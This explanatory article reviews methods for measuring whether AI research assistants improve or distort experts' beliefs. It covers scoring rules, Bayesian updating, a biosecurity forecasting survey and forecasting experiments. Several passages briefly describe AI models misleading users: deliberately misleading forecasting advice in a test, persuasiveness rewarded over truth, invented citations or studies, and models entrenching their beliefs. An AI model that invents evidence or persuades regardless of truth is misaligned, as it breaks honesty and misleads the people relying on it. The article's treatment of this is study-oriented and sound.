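# Measuring whether AI research assistants change what experts believe

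## Belief change as a measure of a research tool

An AI research assistant is an AI system that searches, reads, analyses data, forecasts or advises for someone investigating a question. Some are chatbots that summarise a literature or comment on a draft. Others are coding agents that take a dataset and an instruction, write and run the analysis code, and revise it when something fails. Evaluations of these tools mostly measure users' output or satisfaction. A smaller body of work measures what users believed before and after using the tool, and whether they were right to change their minds.

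Many researchers already use AI in their work. *Coding agents in the social sciences* (Anthropic, 2026), a survey of 1,260 quantitative social scientists by the company that makes the Claude models, found that 81% had used generative AI in their research and 20% used a coding agent more than once a week. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (Eisty, 2026) examined 527 accounts from researchers who write code and found that they used AI mainly for data handling, visualisation, debugging, scientific computing and statistics. In *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026) ran a language model over the data and code behind 4,452 economics publications. The model flagged discrepancies in 3,460 articles or their appendices and developed a new extension in 923 cases.

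Those counts are impressive, but an economist who relies on one of the flagged articles will want to know how far to lower their confidence in its main finding. A slip in an appendix table may not justify lowering it at all.

### Counting what researchers produce

A randomised trial that Anthropic published in December 2026 shows both the strength and the limits of output measures. Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) reports that social scientists given access to Claude Code, the company's coding agent, began 14% more empirical projects over the following half-year than researchers in a control group, but the number of papers they submitted or posted did not rise to match. According to Faisal's *Anthropic Gave 400 Scientists Claude Code* (2026), the team recruited 1,208 researchers in the United States and Canada, set aside 248 who already used coding agents,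 and randomly split the remaining 960 into 400 who got two free months of a paid Claude plan and 560 controls. Access raised the number of papers by an estimated 3.5%, with a confidence interval from −6.4% to +14.5%. A Claude model used as an automated grader rated the two groups' papers about equal in quality.

That interval is wide enough to allow for one extra paper in every seven, and six months is a short time in academic publishing, so the trial is weak evidence that the agent is useless for finishing papers. Even if a three-year follow-up had narrowed the interval tightly around zero, the agent would not necessarily be a poor research tool. A researcher who runs a quick analysis, finds that a favourite hunch fails and drops it has added to the number of projects and learned something, but has no paper to show for it. The number of projects also rises when a colleague starts three because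 starting has become easier, though that colleague may understand none of the three questions any better.

In the same trial, Anthropic found that 39% of the researchers with free access used AI for robustness checks, against 28% of the controls. A robustness check re-runs an analysis under different assumptions to see whether the result holds, and is meant to make the analyst more or less confident in it. Counts of projects and papers don't measure that change in confidence.

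Other evaluations use similar measures. Polanco-Jimenez and Sevilla (2026), in *Evaluating an AI-Powered Research Development Tool for Academic Productivity and Well-being*, registered a 24-month trial that will track papers submitted and published, co-author networks, job satisfaction and work-life balance. These outcomes matter, and a funder or dean may care about little else. User ratings are less reliable. Eisty asked how researchers had checked the AI's code and how confident they were in that checking. Over half the accounts described running the code, while automated tests and review by another person were rare. Researchers' confidence in their checking was associated with their confidence in the tool and in themselves, but not with the kind of checking they reported, so a user's satisfaction may reflect trust they already had.

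### The case for asking about beliefs

Lukas Finnveden argued for a different measure of research tools in *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. "AI for epistemics" means using AI to help people find out what is true. In this argument, AI systems will do a growing share of the work of discovering facts, making forecasts and passing information on, and people who make consequential choices will act on what they come to believe as a result. Finnveden thinks the worst outcomes would mostly be avoidable mistakes, since hardly anyone in power wants a catastrophe. If people could be expected to hold reasonable, well-calibrated beliefs about the risk of an AI takeover, Finnveden's own probability of one would fall by more than half. The weaker claim that a research tool matters largely through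 what its users end up believing does not depend on that estimate.

Belief change alone is a dangerous target, though, because misleading people also changes their beliefs. Finnveden therefore proposes comparing how well an AI can persuade people of true things with how well it can persuade them of anything. A tool that is very persuasive in general, but no more so when the claim is true, promotes false claims as effectively as true ones. The essay also suggests a practical test in which people talk with an AI about a topic and then answer questions about it. If they answer systematically worse than they otherwise would, the AI may be misleading them. In a harsher version, a team makes an AI's forecasting advice as subtly misleading as possible, to see whether the people who receive it notice. A small extension of these proposals would be to record each person's belief before and after the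 conversation, which would show whose beliefs changed and in which direction.

To judge whether a change in belief is an improvement, researchers need a "ground truth", meaning a known correct answer or later outcome against which they can score the belief. Forecasts can be scored once the outcome is known, but the answer to a conceptual question may never be known. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* warns that, on such questions, people are poor judges in the moment of whether an explanation clarified something or merely satisfied them. Training an AI on what people find helpful could then select for persuasiveness. Evaluation has the same problem. Where nobody can check the answers, a measure of belief change may be worse than a count of papers, because it can reward persuasiveness instead of detecting it.

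A second, less often discussed limitation is that measuring beliefs soon after the work is done misses research products that change nobody's mind for years, such as a cleaned dataset or a reusable piece of code. It seems best to treat the two approaches as measuring different things about the same tool.

### Putting numbers on a belief

A credence is a degree of belief stated as a probability. Someone with a credence of 0.6 that a drug works thinks it somewhat more likely than not that it does. The prior is a person's credence before seeing a piece of evidence or using a tool, the posterior is their credence afterwards, and the update is the change between the two. Elicitation is the procedure for asking people to state a belief so that it can be measured.

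*When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that measured the beliefs of 257 medical students in Wuhan before and after AI advice. Each student saw 15 cases, each with five possible medications, one of them correct. For each case, the student spread 100 percentage points over the five options, then predicted how much more concentrated that spread would become after AI advice. The student then saw a recommendation from GPT-4o, which was right in about 73% of cases, and spread the points again.

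Why would anyone state these numbers honestly? People may shade towards 50% to look modest or towards 100% to look expert. The usual remedy is a proper scoring rule, a way of scoring stated probabilities under which a person expects the best score by stating their true credence. The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, is the common example. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower is better. Suppose the event has a true probability q and the expert states p. The expected score is

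q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The last term does not depend on what the expert reports. The first term reaches its minimum of zero when p equals q, so an expert whose credence is q does best by reporting q. Khanna and colleagues used a five-option version of this rule to pay students 2 yuan minus the sum of the squared errors. Students earned 2 yuan for full confidence in the right drug, nothing for full confidence in a wrong one, and 1.20 yuan for spreading their confidence evenly.

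Now take an expert who uses an AI research assistant and moves from 0.6 to 0.8. The expected improvement in Brier score is

(q − 0.6)² − (q − 0.8)².

This comes to +0.04 if q is 0.8 and −0.04 if q is 0.6, with a break-even point at 0.7. In each case the expert made the same update with the same tool, perhaps with the same feeling of having learned something. Whether the update helped or harmed depended on a fact outside the expert's mind, so we can't judge its value from its size.

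In practice, investigators observe only the outcome, not q, and a single outcome is a noisy guide. If the event happens, the expert's score improves by 0.12 (from 0.16 to 0.04); if it does not, the score worsens by 0.28 (from 0.36 to 0.64). Even when 0.8 is exactly right, the move to 0.8 will worsen the expert's score one time in five. This is why serious studies average over many questions or many people.

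With many questions, a study can also assess calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. About 80% of the statements to which a well-calibrated expert gives a probability of 0.8 turn out to be true. Small samples can mislead here too, because even a perfectly calibrated expert will see six or fewer of ten such statements come true about one time in eight. A well-calibrated forecast can also be uninformative. A forecaster who gives the long-run frequency of rain every morning is well calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. The Brier score penalises uninformative forecasts as well as overconfident ones, which is a reason to report it alongside calibration.

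### Size, accuracy, warrant and feeling

"Changing someone's mind" can mean several things, and studies that don't distinguish between them are hard to interpret. The Wuhan team measured the size of an update separately from the accuracy of the resulting belief, and the experiment's registration, *Belief Updating under AI Advice* (Khanna, 2025), lists the two as separate primary outcomes. Students revised their beliefs more when the AI's recommendation came with a written explanation, and the extra revision was larger when the advice was wrong (0.084 on the study's scale) than when it was right (0.030). If the tool had been judged by the size of its users' updates, adding explanations would have raised its score more when its advice was wrong.

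An accurate posterior is one that lies close to the truth. A warranted update is one that the evidence received justifies, whether or not the belief turns out true. They often go together, but they come apart in both directions. Someone who believes a true claim because an AI invented a citation for it has an accurate posterior and no good reason for it. The opposite case is easy to construct from the medical experiment. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the posterior that a student should assign to the recommended drug:

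pμ / [pμ + (1 − p)(1 − μ)/4],

where p is the student's prior for that drug, μ is the AI's accuracy of 0.73, and the 4 stands for the other options, among which the formula spreads the AI's errors evenly. A student with no idea, who gives each drug 0.2, should move to 0.73. In 27% of cases that warranted move leads towards the wrong drug.

The formula can also be used in reverse, to calculate from a student's prior and posterior how accurate the student must have considered the AI. A student who starts at 0.30 should end at about 0.82. If the student ends at 0.85 instead, they have treated the AI as about 77% accurate. (The paper gives a figure near 85% for this example, but its formula does not produce that figure.) Khanna and colleagues found that students shown explanations updated as if the AI were 88% accurate when it was right and 79% accurate when it was wrong.

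This is about as clean a test of warrant as one can hope for, but it still rests on strong assumptions. The student's own information has to be independent of the AI's, given the correct answer, and the student has to know how accurate the AI is. The benchmark also gives the AI's explanation no weight as evidence. A student who can check the stated reasons against what they learned in pharmacology might reasonably change their belief more than the formula allows. The assumption about accuracy is harder to meet outside the laboratory, where few people know how reliable an assistant is on a particular question.

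Experts can also update too little. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues found in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that professional radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight, and that providing the predictions did not improve their performance on average.

People's own reports of changing their minds are a poor substitute for measuring the change. In *Asking About Attitude Change*, Graham and Coppock (2021) told survey respondents about a Republican state legislator accused of sexual harassment and asked whether the accusation made them more or less likely to support him. Among Democrats, 87% answered "less likely", while most Republicans reported no change. Other respondents were randomly assigned to read the same profile with or without the accusation, then rated their support on a seven-point scale. Comparing these two groups showed that the accusation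 had practically no effect on support among Democrats (0.02 points) but lowered it by about two points among Republicans. The most likely explanation is that Democrats had never supported him and used the question to say so. When Graham and Coppock let people state their level of support first, reports of any change fell by 10 percentage points across the topics they tested.

Experts reporting on a technical question may do better than these ordinary respondents did with their political opinions, but there is little reason to count on it. Longitudinal studies cited in the article found that people misremember their past attitudes as closer to their present ones than they were, and an experiment on analysts found that people's own accounts can leave out an AI's influence entirely. Researchers should therefore record the prior before the expert opens the tool, because asking afterwards "did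 this change your mind?" measures something other than belief change.

### When nothing moves, and compared with what

A research tool can do its job without changing what an expert believes. If an expert's credence is 0.8 and the evidence supports 0.8, no change would improve expected accuracy, and moving to 0.6 would reduce it by 0.04. An assistant that searches the literature and finds no reason to change that credence has produced a good result, but an evaluation that rewards belief change will score it as a failure. The search may also have made the expert's belief more stable, which a single credence doesn't show. A credence of 0.8 based on twenty studies should shift less after the next surprising result than one based on two. To measure this, an investigator has to ask a further question, such as how much the expert expects their credence to move on seeing more evidence.

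An expert whose belief doesn't change may have a sound belief or may just be stubborn. *Inaccurate forecasting of a randomized controlled trial* describes people who forecast a trial's results and then learned that a pilot had found no effect. Only those who did not claim expertise in the trial's subject updated as expected, while the self-identified experts barely responded. To distinguish sound beliefs from stubbornness, a study needs some questions on which participants' priors are right and others on which they are wrong. A good assistant should leave the correct priors mostly unchanged.

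Before-and-after records cannot show that the tool caused a change in belief. People also change their minds because they spent an hour thinking about the question, because a colleague said something at lunch, or because being asked twice made them doubt their first answer. A study therefore needs a control group that does the same task without the tool or with a different one. Suppose the right probability is 0.8, and experts who spend an hour with the AI move from 0.6 to 0.8, while comparable experts who spend the hour with an ordinary search engine move from 0.6 to 0.75. The AI group's expected Brier score improves by 0.04 and the control group's by 0.0375, so nearly all of the AI group's improvement would have happened without the AI.

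Random assignment matters as much as having a comparison group. In the baseline survey for its trial, Anthropic found that researchers who had chosen to use coding agents posted about 75% more working papers than others in the same discipline and career stage, but warned that these researchers may have been more productive to begin with. The randomised comparison showed no gap close to that size. Self-selection could distort belief studies in the same way, since people who consult an AI about a question may be the ones who already doubt their answer.

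Control groups now use AI too. In the trial, 35% of the control group used it for data analysis, compared with 42% of those given free access. Anthropic found that regular use of coding agents among the social scientists it surveyed rose from 20% to 40% between March and October 2026. The 14% rise in projects is therefore the effect of free access to one agent on top of whatever AI the control group was already using.

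## Biosecurity experts before and after a trial's results

Experts change their minds in response to study results as well as AI advice. Study results are the simpler case because everyone receives the same evidence and an investigator can read it. In August 2025 Active Site, a nonprofit that measures what AI can do in biology, approached the Forecasting Research Institute about a trial, then under way, of whether access to large language models helps novices do laboratory work. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues describe how the institute asked 77 people to predict the results and to estimate the risk of a human-caused epidemic. The group consisted of 30 superforecasters (people whose past forecasts have proved unusually accurate), 30 biosecurity specialists and 17 virology specialists. Three months later,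 65 of the 77 learned the results and answered again.

### The forecasts and the trial

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report the trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work for eight weeks with either the internet alone or the internet and the leading models of the time. The main outcome was the share of each group that completed three core tasks. Most forecasters expected novices to do better than they did, and expected the models to help.

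| | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, all 77 respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Median forecast, superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast, virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Trial result | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |

The median biosecurity expert's forecast fell between those of the superforecasters and the virologists. This is only thin evidence that forecasting skill helps more than knowledge of the subject. Parry and colleagues compared the virologists with everyone else, and the superforecasters with the two expert groups combined, and found no statistically significant differences at the usual 5% level. The closest to significance was the virologists' higher forecast for the group with models (p = 0.065). When the team repeatedly drew random samples from its respondents, the three groups kept the same order in a little more than 75% of the draws.

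A bigger difficulty is that there was only one trial, and its success rates were low, so anyone inclined to guess low would have looked accurate. In an earlier tournament, the same inclination hurt superforecasters' accuracy. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, superforecasters gave probabilities of only 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1% to the scores that language models later achieved on three benchmarks, while domain experts gave 21.4%, 25% and 43.5%. Over all 38 questions resolved by mid-2025, however, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups performed about equally well.

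How much the trial should have changed anyone's mind depends on the belief in question. Four successes against five give a ratio of success rates of 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The two median forecasts in the table imply a ratio of about 2.25, which is inside the interval, so the trial did not rule out the proportional benefit that forecasters had expected. Active Site cautioned in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that one or two lucky participants could swing the main result. Hong and colleagues later pooled the data from all the tasks and estimated that access to models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, though the interval for that estimate also included no benefit.

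The trial was far more informative about absolute success rates than about whether models help. If the true success rate with models had been 27%, the chance of seeing four or fewer successes among 77 people would have been less than one in a million. An expert could therefore become confident that very few novices can do this work in eight weeks, with or without a model, and still be unsure whether models help. A co-author of the trial, writing for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, considers the measured baseline one of the trial's main contributions because experts had disagreed so much about what novices could do.

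### How far the estimates of risk moved

For the question about risk, respondents estimated the probability that a human-caused outbreak, accidental or deliberate, would cause at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage in 2028. After learning the results, 26 of the 65 returning respondents (40%) lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Fewer than half lowered their estimates, although Parry and colleagues write in their summary that most forecasters revised theirs down slightly.

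A fall from 0.3% to 0.2% removes a third of the estimated risk. By Bayes' rule, someone who makes that change is treating the trial's results as about one and a half times as likely if no such outbreak is coming as if one is. That seems a fairly strong reading of a study of mid-2025 models, since the question is about 2028 and covers accidents as well as attacks. The METR essay notes that four new frontier models came out during the trial, and that trials may understate what models can do for people who have had time to learn to use them. But an expert whose earlier estimate assumed that a quarter of novices would succeed had good reason to lower it.

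The median is also sensitive to which people are included. A footnote says that the starting median was 0.3% for the 65 people who answered twice, and that one chart shows 0.2% for all 77, though the text elsewhere gives 0.3% for all 77 too. If the footnote is right, leaving out 12 people changes the starting median by as much as the trial appears to have changed the final one. The counts of individuals are better evidence. If the 35 people who changed their answers had been equally likely to raise or lower them, a split as uneven as 26 to nine would occur about six times in a thousand.

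That calculation assumes the respondents were independent, but they saw one another's forecasts, as well as the trial's results, before answering again. Their estimates of outbreak risk then converged into a notably narrower range, which Parry and colleagues attribute to both kinds of information. Either alone could have narrowed the range, because respondents may have drawn similar conclusions from the trial, or those with unusual estimates may have felt exposed and moved towards the middle. In the first survey, the middle half of the estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200, so they could have converged a lot without anyone learning anything about biology.

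Most of the changes were decreases, which is slight evidence that respondents weren't just drifting towards the median, since drift should raise estimates about as often as it lowers them. Parry and colleagues also identified the 15 respondents who had forecast the trial best across 12 questions. Six of these 15 lowered their estimate of outbreak risk, as did 20 of the other 50, or 40% of each group. But if surprise at the trial drove the changes, the better forecasters should have changed their estimates less often, because they had less to be surprised about. With only 15 people in the group, the match could easily be chance, and even good forecasters may have overestimated the models.

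The survey had no control group either, and developments in AI over the three months could have changed respondents' views. The institute could have separated the possible causes by randomly assigning respondents to four groups: one given the trial's results, one given the other respondents' forecasts, one given both, and one given neither. With 65 people, each group would have been small, but even a rough comparison would have shown how much of the convergence occurs among people who never see the trial's results.

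Whether such an outbreak occurs in 2028 will not settle who was right either. If none does, a person who said 0.2% will have a Brier score five millionths better than a person who said 0.3%. Investigators who want to judge an update about a rare event therefore need some standard other than the outcome.

### Asking in advance what would change a mind

One such standard uses conditional forecasts, which are answers to questions such as "what would you believe if the result were X?" The institute asked its respondents to imagine that someone repeated the trial in 2026 with newer models. If 5% of the group with models succeeded, the median respondent put the risk of an outbreak in 2028 at 0.3%. If 25% succeeded, against 5% of the group without models, the median rose to 0.7%, and if 50% succeeded, it rose to 1.3%. Respondents evidently thought that such a trial would be relevant to the risk,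 but their estimates rose less than proportionally, since a fivefold advantage from using models only about doubled the median.

Conditional forecasts make it harder for experts to decide after the fact that a result was what they had always expected, or that it was never relevant. They also allow a check on whether a set of beliefs is coherent. Today's credence should equal the average of the conditional credences, weighted by how likely each result is:

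P(outbreak) = P(result 1) × P(outbreak given result 1) + P(result 2) × P(outbreak given result 2) + …

with the results covering every possibility. Suppose an expert accepts the three medians above as their own conditional credences, and thinks the three results are the only possible ones, with probabilities of 80%, 15% and 5%. The weighted average is 0.24% + 0.105% + 0.065%, or 0.41%. If the same expert says that the risk today is 0.3%, something is wrong. They expect, on average, to be more worried after the trial than before it, and in that case they already have a reason to be more worried now.

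The published data do not permit this test, because Parry and colleagues give group medians for the conditional forecasts, and medians can be incoherent even when each expert's forecasts are coherent. For example, three experts might think a low and a high result are equally likely. The first would put the risk at 0.1% after a low result and 0.9% after a high one, so their credence today should be the average, 0.5%. The second would say 0.1% or 0.3%, which averages to 0.2%, and the third 0.3% or 0.5%, which averages to 0.4%. If those averages are their credences today, all three experts are coherent, but the median conditional credences of 0.1% and 0.5% average to 0.3%, while the median credence today is 0.4%.

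A proper test requires each person's current credence, their conditional credences and the probability they give to each result. The hypothetical results must also cover all the possibilities, but 5%, 25% and 50% leave gaps. The institute asked respondents to predict what repeats of the trial would find. After learning the 2025 results, their median forecast for the group with models in 2026 was 7%. The unpublished individual answers might support an approximate version of the test.

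A person can pass the coherence test and still not revise their forecast as they said they would. A possible example comes from an earlier survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, in which 46 experts gave a median annual risk of 0.3% for a large human-caused epidemic in 2028. When asked to assume that an AI had matched the best of several teams of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, they raised it to 1.5%. Most participants did not expect that until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already done it by April 2025. When the institute ran its survey about the trial later that year, the median was 0.3% again.

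Based on the conditional forecasts, one might have expected something closer to 1.5%. But the two surveys had different samples, the later question also counted economic damage, and some respondents may not have known about o3's score. Experts who imagined an AI reaching that score may also have assumed, without saying so, that many other things had changed. The comparison would be much more informative if the same people had answered both times.

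### Testing updates without knowing the answer

The coherence test requires an expert to think through possible results beforehand. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019; published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2021) develops a test that needs only a record of the credences a person states over time. A rational person who changes their mind a lot should, on average, also become more certain. Someone whose credence swings from 0.3 to 0.7 and back every week changes their mind a lot without becoming more certain.

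For a credence p, Augenblick and Rabin measure uncertainty as p(1 − p), which is largest when p is 0.5 and zero when p is 0 or 1. They measure movement as the squared change in credence. For someone who revises beliefs by Bayes' rule, the expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

If a person has a credence of 0.3 and is about to see evidence that is equally likely to move it to 0.5 or 0.1, the credence will change by 0.2 either way, so the movement is 0.2² = 0.04. Uncertainty starts at 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. It rises to 0.25 if the credence goes to 0.5 and drops to 0.09 if it goes to 0.1. These average 0.17, so the expected fall in uncertainty is also 0.04.

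The proof takes one line of algebra. If p′ is the new credence, then

(p′ − p)² − [p(1 − p) − p′(1 − p′)] = (2p − 1)(p − p′).

A Bayesian's new credence must on average equal the old one, so the right-hand side averages to zero. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) calls this requirement the martingale property, and the coherence test relies on the same principle. Too much movement is a sign that people overreact to new evidence or forget what they knew before, while too little suggests that they underreact or favour what they already believe.

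The equality holds only on average, so the test needs many updates. In the example, a perfect Bayesian whose credence goes to 0.5 shows an excess of 0.08 (movement of 0.04 plus a rise of 0.04 in uncertainty), and one whose credence goes to 0.1 shows a shortfall of 0.08. An investigator who saw only that one update from each would wrongly conclude that the first person overreacted and the second underreacted. As a rule of thumb, Augenblick and Rabin recommend using their main version of the test only when the total movement in the data is at least 3, which takes 75 updates of 0.2 each.

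The biosecurity survey could not realistically meet this requirement. A change from 0.3% to 0.2% is a movement of one millionth, so it would take three million such updates to reach the threshold. The 65 respondents were also all reacting to the same trial, so if its results were unusual, all of them would have moved in an unusual direction, and adding respondents would not average that out. The test suits a study in which experts answer many unrelated questions with credences well away from zero.

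Augenblick and Rabin had data of that kind from a forecasting project that ran from 2011 to 2014, with 593,218 probability estimates by 3,408 people on 291 geopolitical events. Movement exceeded the fall in uncertainty by 20%. The excess also looked like a personal trait, because people whose estimates moved too much in the first half of a year tended to show the same pattern in the second half. Brown and Chan (2025), in *How Much Can I Make?*, applied the test to a nationally representative survey about expected wages and found movement more than five times the fall in uncertainty.

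Some of that excess may come from careless answers. Suppose a person truly believes 0.3 but says 0.2 on one day and 0.4 on another. The test counts this as movement, although the belief has not changed. If the errors have a variance of σ², they add 2σ² to the expected excess. A typical error of ten percentage points would add 0.02 per update, half the genuine movement in the worked example. Augenblick and Rabin calculated that, for credences near 0.5, errors would need a standard deviation of about 13 points to explain all of their 20% excess, and thought this implausible. Brown and Chan likewise concluded from simulations that measurement error alone was unlikely to explain their result.

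Researchers have begun to use these tests on AI systems, where the same problem arises. He et al. measured how well a language model's starting belief predicts the direction of its revision. If high credences tend to rise and low ones tend to fall, the model is entrenching its existing beliefs. They found entrenchment on forecasting questions, value-laden questions and judgements of academic papers. Where they could check the answers, more entrenchment was associated with lower accuracy.

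Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, found the opposite when models chose a series of experiments and received data after each round. They showed that noise in the measured beliefs can make a perfectly rational agent appear to overreact. After they corrected for this noise, all the models still overreacted to new data, most strongly in the first round. The two findings are compatible, since one set of models was mostly reasoning and the other was receiving results. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, so in a study that mixes the two, the errors could cancel out on average and go undetected.

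The movement test also misses other errors. When a person starts at exactly 0.5, the term (2p − 1) is zero, so the test cannot detect any mistake in the next update. A group of experts who all begin at 0.5 and move to 0.75 whatever they read will pass. An expert who never reads the evidence will also pass, because their credences look like those of a Bayesian who received none.

A person who responds sensibly to false evidence also passes the test, which is its most troubling gap for work on AI assistants. If an assistant invents a study and the user gives it the weight a real study would deserve, the user's sequence of credences will look normal. An investigator who later learns the right answer can expose many of these cases by adding it to the sequence as a final credence of 0 or 1, but this again requires ground truth.

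### Predicting what a researcher will conclude

When there is no outcome to wait for, a study can use a trusted person's considered judgement instead. *[Part 2] Amplifying generalist research via forecasting*, from December 2019, describes an experiment that did this with Elizabeth Van Nostrand, an independent researcher known for checking the factual claims in books. She chose ten claims from a history of industrialisation in Western Europe. One was that Britain's legal climate before the industrial revolution was more favourable to industry than continental Europe's.

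Van Nostrand spent three minutes on each of the ten claims and recorded her prior as a spread of probabilities over where her credence would settle after ten more hours of research. Forecasters then had a few weeks to predict what she would say after about 45 minutes of research per claim. They did not know which claims she would examine, so they had a reason to take all of them seriously. The organisers picked eight claims at random, and she spent six hours on them in total.

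The organisers wanted her to benefit from the forecasters' research without copying their conclusions. They gave her the sources and arguments from the forecasters' comments but removed the predictions and overall opinions. She saw everything only after she had settled on an answer, which she could then revise, but she did not revise any of her eight answers. The biosecurity survey did not separate evidence from other people's opinions in this way, though doing so would have taken little effort. Still, the lack of revisions is weak evidence that opinions don't matter, since she had just committed to an answer and may have trusted her own research more than the forecasters'.

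The organisers scored each forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, so a perfect forecast scores zero and a confident mistake scores far below zero. The average forecast of 19 people recruited through forecasting and effective altruism networks scored about −0.5, roughly the score for giving 70% to an event that happens. A second group, recruited from an online crowdwork platform, scored about −4, roughly the score for giving 5%.

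Van Nostrand's own priors also scored about −4, so she predicted her own conclusions poorly, even though she knew better than anyone how she works. This does not make her irrational, because the forecasters knew more. They spent around half an hour on each claim, by the organisers' estimate, and she had spent three minutes. But a person with little information can still score reasonably well by spreading their probabilities widely, and a score of −4 suggests that she was too sure of where she would end up. The organisers thought that most of the forecasters' contribution may have come from adding uncertainty. An evaluation of an AI assistant could have the same problem if it records hasty priors, because almost any further work would then look like a large improvement.

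The method did not save money. The companion post, *[Part 1] Amplifying generalist research via forecasting*, estimates that a given sum spent on the network forecasters produced 72% as much value as the same sum spent on Van Nostrand. Most of the improvement came from the first two predictions on each question. Money spent on the crowdworkers had negative value by this measure, because their forecasts of her average answer were worse than her priors. However, the comparison between the two groups is unfair because the crowdworkers did not know whose judgement they were predicting, put in less effort and did not use the more flexible ways of entering a forecast.

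The organisers called the project an exploration and added the crowdworkers only after the first part had finished. The project covered eight claims and one researcher, whose conclusions the forecasters had predicted poorly in two smaller trial runs. Her conclusions were not fully independent of the forecasts, because both drew on sources that the forecasters had found. A misleading source could therefore push the prediction and the final judgement in the same direction and improve the score.

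She may also have been wrong. Her judgments stayed consistent when she spent three more hours on two of the claims and reread her notes on the others a week later, but she could have repeated the same mistakes. Under this design, a forecaster who predicts her errors scores better than one who gives the correct answer instead. The organisers suggested also asking forecasters for their own beliefs, and paying special attention to anyone who could predict hers accurately and still disagreed.

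## Forecasters given an AI assistant

A study of belief change does not need a trusted judge if anyone can look up the answers a few weeks later. Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Augmented Predictions*, used six such questions to test whether an AI assistant makes ordinary people better forecasters. On 21 November 2023, participants predicted figures for the end of December, such as the number of migrants crossing the Mediterranean by sea and the dollar-rouble exchange rate. They could enter any number.

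### A good adviser and a bad one

The team recruited 1,152 people through Prolific, an online service that pays people to take part in research, and randomly assigned them to three groups. It kept the 991 who passed an attention check and used their chatbot at least once. Two groups used GPT-4-Turbo, then one of the strongest models, without internet access. The team instructed one group's chatbot to reason like a superforecaster, starting from base rates (how often similar things have happened) and giving a range as well as a best estimate. It instructed the other group's chatbot to neglect base rates and be overconfident. The control group used DaVinci-003, a much weaker model, with instructions not to give forecasts.

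The team measured error as the distance between a forecast and the true figure. To put the six questions on one scale, it divided each error by the standard deviation of the control group's errors, after limiting the most extreme values. The average error was 0.89 in the control group, 0.68 with the superforecasting assistant (24% lower) and 0.64 with the biased one (28% lower). The biased assistant had the lowest error even though it was intended to be bad, but the difference between the two assistants could easily be due to chance (p = 0.391).

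One question, about bitcoin's hash rate, strongly affected this result. The hash rate measures the computing power of the bitcoin network, and many participants seem to have confused it with the price of a bitcoin, which is a far smaller number. The biased assistant tended to give inflated figures, and its users' median answer was about 100,000 times higher than the others', which brought it much closer to the truth. Without this question, the superforecasting assistant reduced error by 41% and the biased one by 29%, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.024). The team had not planned to drop the question, so this second analysis is exploratory, though the confusion is a good reason to prefer it.

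An assistant told to forecast badly still reduced its users' average error by more than a quarter. The table shows the forecasts that the two assistants gave when the team asked them each question directly, alongside the average errors of the people who used them.

| Question | Superforecasting assistant's own forecast | Biased assistant's own forecast | Error, control group | Error, superforecasting group | Error, biased group |
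|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US transport share index | 6% too low | 13% too high | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| Migrants arriving by sea | 20% too high | 471% too high | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.68 |
| Bitcoin hash rate | 49% too low | 57% too high | 1.99 | 2.10 | 1.47 |
| Commercial flights | 4% too low | 46% too high | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| AI papers posted online | 55% too low | 322% too high | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.47 |
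| Dollar–rouble rate | 15% too low | 70% too high | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.78 |

### Why bad advice might help

Copying alone cannot explain the whole pattern. The superforecasting assistant's own forecast was closer to the truth on all six questions, so its users would have done better on all six if everyone had copied their assistant's forecast, but they did better on only three. This test is rough because the models' answers vary between conversations, and a participant may have received a different number from the one in the table.

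The choice of control group explains some of the gain. The two assistants ran on a stronger model than the control chatbot, and they also discussed numbers, which it did not. Schoenegger and colleagues chose a weak chatbot over no chatbot so that all three groups would spend time engaging with the questions. They think it unlikely that AI assistants make people forecast worse than they would alone, but acknowledge that their data cannot rule it out. A fourth group, using GPT-4-Turbo instructed not to forecast, would have shown how much of the gain came from the numbers.

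The biased assistant could also have given its users useful information, since a model that exaggerates can still explain what a hash rate is and which units it is measured in. Schoenegger and colleagues suspect that discussing numbers with the assistant, and the thinking this prompted, mattered more than the quality of its forecasts.

A simpler possibility is that the assistants mainly prevented wild guesses. Someone with no idea how many commercial flights operate in a day might guess ten times too many, an error of 900%. If they instead adopt an assistant's figure that is 46% too high, the advice is bad but their error is still much smaller. The control group's errors on this question fit this explanation. They averaged 0.39 with a standard deviation of 1, and since errors cannot be negative, a few people must have been very far off.

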